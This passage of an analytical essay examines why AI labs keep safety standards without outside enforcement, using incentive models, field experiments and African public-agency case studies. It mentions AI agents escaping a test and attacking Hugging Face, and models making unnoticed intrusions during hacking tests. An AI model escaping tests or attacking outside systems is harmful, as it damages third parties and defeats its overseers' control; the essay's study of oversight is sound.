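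Even if Anthropic was motivated, it seems clear to me that it was short of operational capacity, and not only in its hacking tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report that the company published in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on conversations with its contractors. Again the company believed in its safeguard, and for eleven months nobody noticed the gap. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its goals will require coordination across many departments, and both lapses were failures of coordination.

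Anthropic's motivation is harder to judge. It searched its old records without being ordered to, published what it found and told the victims. But it looked only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's replies suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

Low capacity is a weaker excuse for a rich AI company than for a Nigerian agency, because the company mostly chooses its capacity. The agency can't hire better engineers next year if the treasury won't pay for them. Anthropic decided how many training environments to produce and how many people to hire to check them, and it could have produced fewer. If a company regularly builds faster than it can check, the shortage of checkers is evidence about its priorities, however sincere its safety staff are.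 The spring push counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company moved people off products before any scandal forced it to. But most of those people went back once their teams had met the criteria, so a better sign would be whether checking keeps pace with building from now on.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

A leader can also announce a goal without securing the means to reach it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured at that point. Research on large models can't be done without computing power, and the people who build and sell products want it too.

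OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had in mid-2023, excluding anything it bought later. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 two years later, the team's 20 units would have shrunk from a fifth of the total to a fiftieth. OpenAI also published no timetable, so nobody outside could tell in any given month whether the team was getting its share.

The team lasted less than a year. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests. The team had talent and senior backing, since Sutskever was a co-founder and the company's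 chief scientist, but it had no share of computing power that it could use without asking. An owner intent on keeping such a promise could have put the machines under the team's control on the first day.

OpenAI's present arrangements deal more with authority than with resources. Under the safety rules it issued in April 2025, an internal advisory group reviews dangerous capabilities and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that this committee could require safeguards or halt the release of a model. The committee has the power that Ruth lacked at Castlegate. But its members are directors, not engineers who work with the test logs, so they depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong. The power to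 halt a release also comes too late to prevent accidents during testing, such as the one in July 2026, when agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face.

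## Why people keep to safety standards that nobody outside enforces

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a faulty release only if somebody finds the fault and reports it. An engineer may have to read test records for a week to find it, and no inspector will check whether she read them all. She may do so because she cares about the result, because she wants her colleagues' respect, because her pay depends on it, or because she fears a lawsuit.

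### Mission, reputation, money and liability

Mission motivation, the willingness to put in effort because one values the result, doesn't depend on being watched, so it should survive weak oversight best. But it doesn't always favour safety. When Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a message about why he had helped to found the company. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he wrote about the risk of losing control of powerful AI and about his father, who died of a disease that later became curable. Someone who thinks mainly about the cures may feel that every extra month of testing lets more people die.

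Professional reputation motivates people to keep to safety standards only where others can see their work. An engineer who publishes a good paper on safety will become known for it, but hardly anyone will hear that she reads test records to the end. Nobody's reputation suffered while the records of Anthropic's accidental intrusions went unread, because nobody knew about the intrusions.

Money motivates people just as well without a regulator, but only to do what the payer wants. Customers will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay for one that won't help a stranger attack a power station.

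Fear of liability can also keep companies to safety standards where regulation is weak, because a court can award damages for harm that no safety rule covers. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. However, this deterrent is limited because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $15 billion. A precaution that removed the risk for $40 billion a year would therefore cost the owners more than it saved them, even though it would be well worth the money for the world as a whole.

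An insurer might insist on precautions, but only if it is willing to cover the risk. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. Liability should therefore make a company more careful about leaked customer data than about catastrophes.

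### A model of motivated workers

The economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, offer a simple way to think about how mission and money combine. A worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that her project succeeds. If it does, she gets a bonus b and the satisfaction m of a result she values. She gets a fixed wage w either way, and effort costs her e²/2, so each extra bit is harder than the last. On average she ends up with:

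w + e(b + m) − e²/2

A little more effort brings her b + m and costs her e, so she stops where e = b + m.

Suppose Petra looks for faults in test records. She gets a bonus of 0.2 for finding a fault, and finding it is worth another 0.3 to her because she cares about the mission. Her effort is the sum of the two, 0.5, and she finds the fault half the time. If her employer removes the bonus, her effort falls to 0.3. If she keeps the bonus but stops caring about the mission, it falls to 0.2. With neither, she makes no effort, because she gets her wage anyway. An employer who can't tell whether she found the faults can't pay her for finding them, so where checking is weak, she makes only the 0.3 of effort that comes from caring about the mission.

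The model also predicts the bonus an employer will pay. If the worker has no good offers elsewhere, the best bonus is half the difference between how much the employer values success and how much she does. An employer who values it at 0.6 would pay Petra 0.15 and get an effort of 0.45. The same employer would pay a colleague who cared only about money 0.3 and get an effort of 0.3. If Petra valued success more than her employer did, the best bonus would be zero. A company that cares less about safety than its safety staff do can therefore pay them no bonus for it and rely on their own motivation.

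Besley and Ghatak stress that mission value depends on whom people work for. If Petra decides that her company no longer believes in its mission, her m may drop to zero and her effort to 0.2, even though her pay and duties haven't changed. The same could happen in a government department if a new minister has different aims.

They take the worker's motivation as given, so in their model a bonus can only add to it. Other researchers think payment can displace motivation, which they call crowding out. If the bonus of 0.2 made Petra feel like a hired hand and cut her mission value from 0.3 to 0.05, her effort would be 0.25, less than she would have given without the bonus.

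### Rewards for work that is easy to count

Petra's job so far has only one task. The borehole official has several, and she files her site reports on time but neglects the land dispute. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out the theory behind such cases in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, in which pay affects how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work. Their example is teachers paid by test scores, who may neglect their students' curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a geography teacher in South Carolina was caught giving her students test answers.

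Suppose Petra also helps to ship products. Her company can count launches, so it pays a bonus for them, but it can't measure how well she looks for faults, and only her mission value of 0.3 makes her do it. Let s be her effort on shipping and f her effort on finding faults, and let the cost be s²/2 + f²/2 + sf/2. The last term means that effort on one task makes the other more tiring. Her best choice is then:

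| Bonus for shipping | Effort on shipping | Effort on finding faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 |

Petra cares about safety equally in every row. A manager who saw only the launches would think that the bonus had worked very well.

A bonus for each fault found would encourage Petra to report many trivial faults. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be better, even for someone whose output on one task is easy to measure. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. At Petra's company, the people who look for faults would get a flat salary and no launch bonus.

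### Experiments in hair salons and villages

*No margin, no mission?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack, 2014) describes an experiment with a public health organisation that trained hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, to sell female condoms, which help to prevent HIV. The researchers randomly assigned 1,222 stylists by neighbourhood to four groups, and 771 took the training. One group got no reward, one kept 10% of the price of each pack and one kept 90%. Instead of money, the fourth got a thermometer-shaped display in the shop, with a star for every sale.

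The stars raised sales far more than the money did. The researchers estimate that the stylists would have sold 22,496 condoms in a year if all of them had been on the star scheme, against 12,504 with the 90% margin, 11,938 with the 10% margin and 10,686 with no reward. The effect lasted all year, so it wasn't just due to novelty. Some shops in the other groups got a similar display whose stars showed average sales in the area, and it had no effect on sales. This suggests that the star scheme's display didn't work by advertising the product.

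Stars had a larger effect where more neighbouring salons were on the same scheme, as we would expect if stylists cared what their peers thought. They also worked better for stylists who cared about the cause. To measure this motivation, the researchers had given each stylist 12,500 kwacha to keep or donate to an HIV charity. J-PAL's *The Role of Incentives in the Distribution of Public Goods in Zambia* reports that stars were more than twice as effective for motivated stylists.

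The experiment is weaker evidence against bonuses than it looks, because the stylists could earn little money. A pack sold for 500 kwacha, and stylists restocked nine packs on average. At a 90% margin, that comes to about 4,000 kwacha for the year, a tenth of what they were paid for attending the one-day training. Money did raise sales among the poorest stylists.

*Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan 2023) comes closer to the problem of weak oversight. Khan studied women employed by the Pakistani government as community health workers in Haripur district. They are supposed to visit every household in their area each month, but their managers don't monitor the visits. Khan randomly assigned workers in 710 communities to different treatments. Some attended three monthly sessions in which they watched the district health officer explain the mission and then discussed it.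 Others could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their monthly salary for visiting more households, and some got both. Another group received skills training that didn't mention the mission, and this made no significant difference to visits.

Khan surveyed ten random households in each community every month. He also scored the workers on other tasks, such as checking pregnant women and children and teaching families how to prevent disease.

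| | Households visited | Other tasks (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 35.3% | – |
| Mission sessions | 41.0% | +0.125 |
| Bonus | 45.0% | no change |
| Both | 42.4% | +0.135 |

The bonus increased visits, but only the mission sessions also improved the other tasks. Child vaccination rose after the mission sessions but not after the bonus alone. Together, the two treatments raised visits by 7.1 percentage points, less than half of 15.4, the sum of their separate effects. Khan attributes this to workers who received both treatments spending longer on the health of mothers and children and going to more distant homes, giving up part of the bonus to do the job better. The version published in the American Economic Review (Khan 2025) also finds that mission training improved both visits and the other tasks.

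Neither experiment found crowding out, although J-PAL notes that earlier evidence had pointed to it. The Pakistani bonus also didn't make workers neglect their unpaid tasks, although the table for Petra might lead us to expect that it would. But the bonus was small, and the workers had time to spare because they were missing most of their visits. An engineer who already works sixty hours a week would have to drop one task to add another.

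In the first row of Khan's table, health workers with a worthwhile job and no monitoring reached about a third of the households they were supposed to visit. With the mission sessions, they still missed well over half. On this evidence, mission motivation survives without oversight but is a poor replacement for it.

### Shares as a very large bonus

A bonus of 2.9% is tiny compared with what AI company staff can earn from shares. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to $2 million in shares from each person who had worked there for at least two years, at a $61.5 billion valuation (The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including staff options and similar claims. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,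 but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, while most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. OpenAI is reportedly planning to list in 2027 or sooner.

One engineer's diligence hardly moves the share price of a company with more than 5,000 employees, so owning shares probably does little to change how carefully Petra reads her records. Her shares matter more when she decides whether to recommend a delay. If she owns $5 million of shares and a delay would lower the price by 2%, she would lose $100,000. Shares also undermine the separation of jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend, because safety staff who own shares get richer when a launch goes well, even if they have flat salaries and no launch bonuses.

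Staff who own shares lose money in a scandal, which gives them a reason to prevent one. As with liability, though, their losses are limited, because shares can't fall below zero however bad the disaster. Wealth may also make people more independent, since an engineer who has already sold $2 million of shares can afford to resign. Some Anthropic employees have pledged shares to charity, which weakens the selfish motive, but they still have a reason to want those shares to be worth as much as possible.

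### Ownership structures meant to limit profit pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to keep investors from deciding how much to spend on safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and when it set up a commercial company, the nonprofit's board kept control. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

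OpenAI's board could legally dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff. The employees' reasons for opposing the decision are hard to separate. Many were loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, because a planned sale of employee shares, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in doubt while he was out. The dispute shows that a board with a mission can lose to employees who don't accept its decision. It doesn't prove that financial interests outweighed safety concerns, because the dispute was not clearly about safety.

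OpenAI's 2025 restructuring turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public purpose against profit. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticised the restructuring, calls this rule the most important concession the two attorneys general obtained. Some evidence suggests that the rule affects decisions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back.

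The coalition's other findings are less encouraging. In September 2026 Kolter was still the only director on the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's. The committee's members are part-time, and the coalition found no public sign that they have their own staff to help with oversight. On 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After the agents crashed a server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this. The nonprofit also owns a stake of nearly $200 billion in the company, so its charitable work benefits when the company grows.

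Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so public shareholders can't outvote them on those matters. If the group has fewer than three founders for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the share disappears.

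This protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it leaves much depending on the founders, who own shares themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI blogger thezvi concludes from the listing documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The Trust has not yet had a public conflict with the founders comparable to the one at OpenAI in 2023, so its strength has to be judged mostly from its written rules.

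Anthropic faces commercial pressure from its spending commitments as well as its shareholders. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to the Tech Portal. Almost $70 billion of that is due within a year, roughly what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. It has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a few slow months wouldn't ruin it. But no voting structure can change what it owes its suppliers, so a long pause would be expensive even if every shareholder put safety ahead of profit.

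### Staff letters and resignations

The events of November 2023 show how much power AI staff have when they act together. They are hard to replace and rivals would gladly hire them, so it matters a good deal whether they use that power for safety.

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI that automates AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. More than 1,200 employees signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signers asked the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown, but they did not ask any company to slow down now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

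In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by putting the race to build the most advanced model ahead of safety. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, had already left in February, writing that it was hard to make sure the company's values guided its actions. The same week, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT (Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*).

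The case that such pressure works rests largely on timing. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Amodei published his call, "We Must Pace the Frontier", on 12 September, and Anthropic also took action, with outside evaluators working in the company within days. Companies also have a lasting reason to listen, since safety-minded recruits may prefer a careful employer.

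But Amodei had signed the July statement six weeks before Coxon's post, so he hardly needed Coxon to persuade him that AI might have to slow down. The summer's escapes and the threat of new laws were pushing companies in the same direction. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which required little of them. They would have been less likely to endorse it if it had committed them to cancelling a launch. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the statement played down the danger.

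So far, there is much better evidence that staff have changed what AI companies say than that they have changed when models come out. On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. In thezvi's reading of the listing documents, though, the company will accept embedded evaluators but won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

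Staff pressure is also weakest where it would be most useful. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who compared the number of signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed the letter by the first evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind. thezvi adds that Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. People who worry about AI tend to choose the company that seems most careful, which leaves fewer of them to object elsewhere.

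When worried employees resign, safety effort falls at the company they leave. Suppose three members of a ten-person safety team have a mission value of 0.5 and the other seven have 0.2, with no bonus for anyone. By Besley and Ghatak's formula, their average effort is 0.29. If the three resign in protest and the company replaces them with people like the other seven, the average falls to 0.20, a drop of nearly a third. The protest has to improve the company's decisions enough to make up for the lost effort.

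## Well-run agencies in badly run states, and what happens when the founder leaves

A company that loses its most committed safety staff may lose whatever made it careful. Researchers who study governments have long seen the same risk in "pockets of effectiveness", which Michael Roll defines in *The State that Works* as public organisations that provide their services relatively effectively in countries where most public organisations do not. An agency can therefore qualify with weaker performance where the rest of the government is worse.

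For a study in Nigeria, Roll's team also required an organisation to serve the public good, be able to do so nationwide, and have performed well for at least five years. Leonard (2008), in *Where Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States*, prefers ten years, long enough to cover a political cycle.

Lawful conduct is a harder criterion to apply, and a list of well-run agencies can include some that nobody should copy. Leonard notes that reformers may want less corruption, less abuse of power or less waste, and that an agency can do well on one of these and badly on another. Roll's experts chose Nigeria's Economic and Financial Crimes Commission (EFCC) as one of the country's seven most effective organisations, yet Human Rights Watch describes evidence that the commission pursued targets selectively, partly to suit the president of the day.

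### The trouble with studying only successes

Roll's experts drew up a list of good performers and then picked the best seven. The experts relied on opinion polls, press reports and informants where statistics were poor. This is a sensible way to find successes, but it can't show why they succeeded.

Suppose a country has 100 struggling agencies. Eighty get an energetic new head and twenty get a dull one. Five years later, eight agencies from the first group and two from the second are working well. Energy made no difference, since one agency in ten succeeded under either kind of head. But a researcher who visits only the ten successes will meet eight energetic heads and may conclude that energy explains the success, because she can't see the true pattern without visiting the failures too.

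Andrews (2013), in *Explaining positive deviance in public sector reforms in development*, cites a World Bank study of 80 countries whose public sectors the bank helped to reform between 2007 and 2009. Fewer than 40% improved their governance scores in that time, and the quality of public administration rose in only 13%. Yet nearly all the research on well-run agencies in badly run states consists of a few case studies of successes. Leonard names one exception, Barbara Grosh's study of all of Kenya's state farming enterprises, good and bad, over twenty years.

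### Leonard's five explanations

Case studies produce explanations for good performance faster than anyone can test them. Leonard collected more than fifty of these explanations and sorted them into five groups by main cause.

| Main cause | A prediction from this group |
|---|---|
| Leadership and management | Agencies that reward staff for performance do better |
| The agency's function | Agencies do better if their benefits are large, quick, easy to see and go to a group that knows it benefits |
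| The process of reform | Reforms survive more often if the benefits arrive before the costs |
| Political institutions | The more people who can veto a reform, the harder it is to start and to undo |
| The balance of power and interests | Agencies do better if the people they serve organise around a shared interest, not around a patron |

Leonard compares doctors who cure patients with those who prevent disease. He thinks the second group has less power because the results of prevention become visible only now and then. This is discouraging for AI safety, since a team that prevents rare AI disasters has even fewer visible results than a vaccination service.

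Leonard gives the five groups different weight. He expects good management to be most closely linked to performance, but asks why every agency doesn't adopt it. Donors have spent heavily on teaching it, with little effect. He concludes that the balance of power around an agency mostly determines whether good management takes hold.

He doesn't think reformers should give up where that balance is unfavourable. He points out that a one-in-three chance of quadrupling your money is better than near-certain interest of 2%. On average, the gamble turns $100 into about $133.

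### Good leaders or powerful protectors

The best evidence in Leonard's survey that leadership matters is a 1984 study by Milton Esman and Norman Uphoff of 150 local organisations for rural development. They found that management was more strongly associated with performance than context was. Uphoff later told Leonard that he saw no sign in his collections of success stories that an organisation's place in the government mattered.

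But Esman and Uphoff left out government agencies and studied only organisations that somebody had already documented. A president is less of a threat to a village cooperative than to a tax office, so their study may understate the effect of politics. The Italian and Russian studies of officials who changed offices also suggest that leadership matters, but each compared officials who worked under the same national rules.

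The first argument that politics explains well-run agencies is that they seem to cluster in certain parts of government. *The politics of state capacity and development in Africa* (Hickey 2019) reports on surveys that asked experts to identify the best-performing public bodies in Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Zambia. They mainly named finance ministries, central banks and tax authorities. If a good leader were enough, we would expect as many successes in irrigation or primary schools. Rulers need tax revenue and a stable currency to stay in power, so they have a reason to protect the agencies that provide them. The experts may also have named central banks more often than irrigation agencies because they knew more about them.

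Hickey's review also covers agencies whose function stayed the same while the rulers changed. In Brazil, several agencies for oil, power and statistics flourished under President Getúlio Vargas between 1937 and 1946, then suffered when civilian rule and party competition returned. Ghana's national oil company did better under some governments than others, but its Cocoa Board stayed protected whichever party ruled, because every government needs the foreign currency that cocoa earns.

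Several of the studies Hickey reviews suggest that pockets last longer where one group holds power securely, since rulers who may lose the next election have less reason to invest in an agency that will outlast them. He regards this apparent link to authoritarian rule as a problem. *Pockets of Effectiveness and the Politics of State-building and Development in Africa*, the book he edited from the same research, identifies two possible routes to a more capable state, both of which depend on how social and political power is distributed. Roll (2023), in *From pockets of effectiveness to topographies of state performance?*, credits the book with studying the links between politics and performance systematically, which earlier work had not done.

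Roll himself argues that a well-run agency needs both a powerful politician's backing and a capable first leader. The politician wants a particular service to work and gives the agency independence, legal powers and protection. Roll's best example is an agency that had to keep people from buying fake medicine.

### Nigeria's drug agency under Dora Akunyili

Nigeria's military government set up the National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control (NAFDAC) in 1993. It was still ineffective in 2001, after the return to democracy, when President Olusegun Obasanjo put Dora Akunyili in charge. Roll cites an estimate that about 80% of the medicines on sale that year were deficient in some way. Some West African countries had banned all medicines made in Nigeria.

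Shortly after Akunyili's appointment, the agency took over its own recruitment, promotions and finances from the health ministry. It introduced new procedures for registering products and their makers, and it revised its fees and fines, which from 2003 brought in more than two-thirds of its income. According to Roll (2011), in *Can 'Pockets of Effectiveness' trigger public sector transformation in Africa?*, the agency could also prosecute offenders itself, so it did not have to rely on police who might ignore its cases. Akunyili also traced fakes to their countries of origin in Asia and negotiated joint enforcement agreements there, according to a 2025 editorial on allAfrica.

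By its own count, the agency destroyed more than $200 million worth of substandard products between 2001 and 2009 and won 45 convictions over counterfeit drugs. In response, counterfeiters burned laboratories and offices, threatened inspectors and tried to bribe Akunyili. Gunmen also shot at her car, and she told Time that a bullet went through her headscarf and grazed her scalp.

The main measure of her success is a 2006 survey, which found that 16.7% of all drugs sold were fake, down from about 41% in 2001. The share of unregistered drugs fell from 68% to 19%. In a national poll published in 2007, 70% of Nigerians rated the agency effective, 12 percentage points more than the next-highest-rated government body.

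These figures are inexact. The 41% is an average of various studies from before 2001, while the 16.7% comes from a single survey, so part of the fall may be due to a change of method. Definitions also matter, since other researchers had put the share of deficient medicines at 80%, about twice the share of fakes. The Conversation's *Dora Akunyili* says good figures are rare because testing a drug that sells for a few pence can cost hundreds of dollars. The evidence that things improved is better than the evidence of how much. Countries that had banned Nigerian medicines, and had no reason to favour Akunyili, lifted their bans.

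She had strong political backing from Obasanjo. Fake medicines were damaging Nigeria's reputation abroad, which he cared about partly because he was negotiating relief on the country's foreign debt. His support for reform was selective, and Chatham House lists fluctuating political will, too little money and slow courts among the obstacles to his wider programme. Roll's second Nigerian case, an agency against human trafficking, also had a patron near the top, the vice-president's wife, who had founded an anti-trafficking charity. The agency won 57 convictions between its creation in 2003 and mid-2009.

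Akunyili sought this support. Roll found that the heads of both agencies negotiated with the president for better laws and more independence. But Obasanjo had an interest in her success before she had achieved anything, which helps explain why he listened. Akunyili also had the legal power to punish the people causing the harm, a power that a careful AI company lacks.

The agency kept working after Akunyili left at the end of 2008 to become information minister. Paul Orhii succeeded her early in 2009. NAFDAC reports that by January 2010 it had bought six devices for detecting counterfeits, trained staff to use them and begun a national survey that covered 33 states and the capital territory.

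Between 2011 and 2018, however, the agency had no offices at the ports. In Oxford Business Group's interview *Moji Adeyeye, Director-General, National Agency for Food and Drug Administration and Control*, its later head said that Nigeria became a haven for counterfeit and substandard medicines in those years, and that matters improved once her inspectors returned. That comparison makes her own tenure look better, so her account doesn't settle how bad things became. But an agency that can't inspect imports where they arrive has lost much of its power over them. The agreements with Asian countries seem to have lapsed as well, since the editorial on allAfrica urges Adeyeye to reopen those channels.

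The agency was a lasting success by Roll's five-year standard but is a doubtful case by Leonard's ten-year standard, because it lost the ports ten years after Akunyili arrived. allAfrica's 2026 commentary *For Nigeria's Survival* attributes the difference between her and her successors to Obasanjo, who gave his agency heads access and praised them in public. That is one columnist's opinion, but it fits the dates. Obasanjo left office before Akunyili did, so it is hard to tell which departure mattered more.

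### How a small group keeps its own standards

A president's protection can give officials the chance to do honest work, but they may not take it. McDonnell's *Patchwork Leviathan* offers an explanation of why some do. According to the Kellogg Institute's summary of her earlier article on the subject, she compared organisations within the Ghanaian state and then looked at historical cases from the United States, China, Kenya and Nigeria. She argues that where skilled and conscientious officials are rare, how a government distributes them matters a great deal.

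A few careful officials can make part of a badly run ministry work if they are in the same office. Suppose a ministry has ten offices of ten people each, only ten of its officials are careful, and three people in an office must check each file. If each office has one careful official, no file gets three careful checks, but if all ten work in one office, every file there does.

Such a group can also develop its own customs. Colleagues in the careful office would despise a clerk for taking a bribe, even though most of the ministry may think her foolish for refusing one. McDonnell calls these groups interstitial because they sit inside a larger institution but follow practices at odds with it. She adds in her abstract, which Opalo quotes in *Patchwork Leviathans?*, that they also differ from well-run organisations in Western countries. Copying a good foreign agency's organisation chart is therefore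 unlikely to create such a group.

If McDonnell is right, AI researchers who care about safety may achieve more by gathering in one company than by spreading out across many. But this would leave other companies with fewer people pushing for safety. Roll found that the most committed officials tend to join the well-run agencies, which leaves fewer reformers in the ministries.

The good agencies rarely make up for this by improving the others. Roll considered three ways they might: politicians or voters could demand the same standard elsewhere, other officials could imitate it, or staff could take their habits to new jobs. He found little reason to expect any of these in the countries he studied. Presidents care about only a few services, and better pay gives staff a reason to stay. The pay and publicity also make other departments envious, so they are more likely to obstruct a successful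 agency than to copy it.

### One champion or many leaders

Like many accounts of reform, Akunyili's story centers on one leader. Andrews compared two theories to test whether successful reforms usually depend on such a person. In the first, a champion with authority chooses a solution, plans every step and carries out the plan. In the second, people start with a problem, try things out and keep what works, and many of them take the lead at some point.

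Andrews drew his cases from a Princeton University collection about reforms in once-fragile states. Two graduate students checked 40 candidates, and he kept the 30 that both considered real successes with enough detail to analyse. Twelve graduate students then coded the cases by answering a questionnaire, mostly on scales of three or five points. At least two people coded each case, and Andrews averaged their answers where they differed. For ten cases, he also asked people involved in the reforms, who agreed with more than 90% of the codes.

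| Statement about the reform | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A problem motivated it | 4.2 |
| Reformers knew its full content at the start | 2.4 |
| Its content emerged through trial and error | 3.4 |
| Reformers planned it fully and followed the plan | 2.3 |

These scores favour step-by-step problem solving, as does the finding that 28 of the 30 reforms ended up mixing ideas from different places, while the other two copied a foreign model.

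The results on leadership are less clear. In 12 cases, both coders named the same person as the leader. Andrews counts the other 18 as support for shared leadership, but in eight of those, one coder saw a clear leader and the other did not. Both coders agreed that there were several leaders, or no single one, in only seven cases, so a single leader was more common where the coders agreed.

Andrews's evidence on what the leaders did is better. The coders found an average of 19 people or groups per case who did some of the work of leading, such as spotting a problem, proposing a solution or bringing people together. When a case had one clear leader, that person mainly authorised the change, motivated people and assembled teams. Published case studies tend to emphasise heroes, so they are unlikely to overstate how many other people helped. A champion may therefore be important but do only a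 small part of the work.

Andrews admits that his sample has no failures, so he can't tell from it which approach succeeds more often. He also didn't test which reforms last. But a reform probably loses less when one person leaves if eighteen others understand how it works.

### What protects an agency after its founder

Some evidence on how long improvements last comes from agencies that researchers did not select for their success. From the 1990s, donors encouraged poorer countries to turn government departments into semi-independent executive agencies. Roll reviewed the research and found that these agencies often improved at first and then declined. A leader who wants her work to last therefore has to plan for her departure. The cases suggest that she should train successors, get the rules into law and the budget, and find allies outside the agency.

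Training a successor guards against an ordinary departure but offers little protection from a hostile superior. When managers left the Indian weaving mills, some of their practices went with them, and a deputy who understood those practices might have saved them. Nuhu Ribadu, who built the EFCC from nothing, faced a different problem. After Obasanjo left office, Ribadu tried to prosecute James Ibori, a powerful former governor who was close to the new president, Umaru Yar'Adua. Two weeks later, Human Rights Watch reports, Ribadu lost his job. An able deputy would not have solved the problem, because Nigeria's president nominates the commission's head and could have nominated someone else. GI-ACE (2021), a research programme on corruption, found that Nigeria's anti-corruption agencies work better under non-partisan practitioners and decline under stopgap heads and political proxies.

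Formal independence and separate funding didn't protect agencies either. Vargas's agencies in Brazil had considerable independence and funding outside the normal budget, but later governments undermined them. In Tanzania, executive agencies had independence on paper, but their ministries kept control of important staffing decisions and often took no interest in their results. Leonard calls purely formal independence an illusion, since nearly every public body needs something more from the state and has to earn its freedom by convincing powerful people that its work is worth protecting.

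Law still makes a difference. The EFCC and the drug agency both survived after Ribadu and Akunyili left, and abolishing a body created by statute takes more effort than ignoring a memo. But the EFCC lost a determined chief, and the drug agency lost access to the ports. Written rules seem to protect an agency's existence better than its work, so a founder should try to get the work itself into the rules, for example by naming the ports that inspectors may enter.

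The value of allies outside the agency is the hardest to judge, because people who admire an agency don't always protect it. Ribadu was good with the media and still lost his post. Akunyili won over consumers and drug makers, whose trade revived once people trusted Nigerian medicines, but their goodwill did not stop her agency from losing its place at the ports. The Cocoa Board did better because any government that neglected it would soon run short of foreign currency. Roll advises agency heads to build support among journalists, academics, civic groups and foreign governments without making the president feel threatened, which is difficult if the agency's job includes prosecuting his friends.

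At an AI company, the chief executive has the president's role. The head of testing at Northlight, whose two-day check disappeared after she left, could have trained a deputy to believe in it and secured a budget that paid for the second engineer. She would have found it much harder to recruit an ally like Ghana's finance ministry, which notices within months if cocoa revenue stops. If Northlight stops checking its test machines, nobody outside the company will notice until a model escapes.

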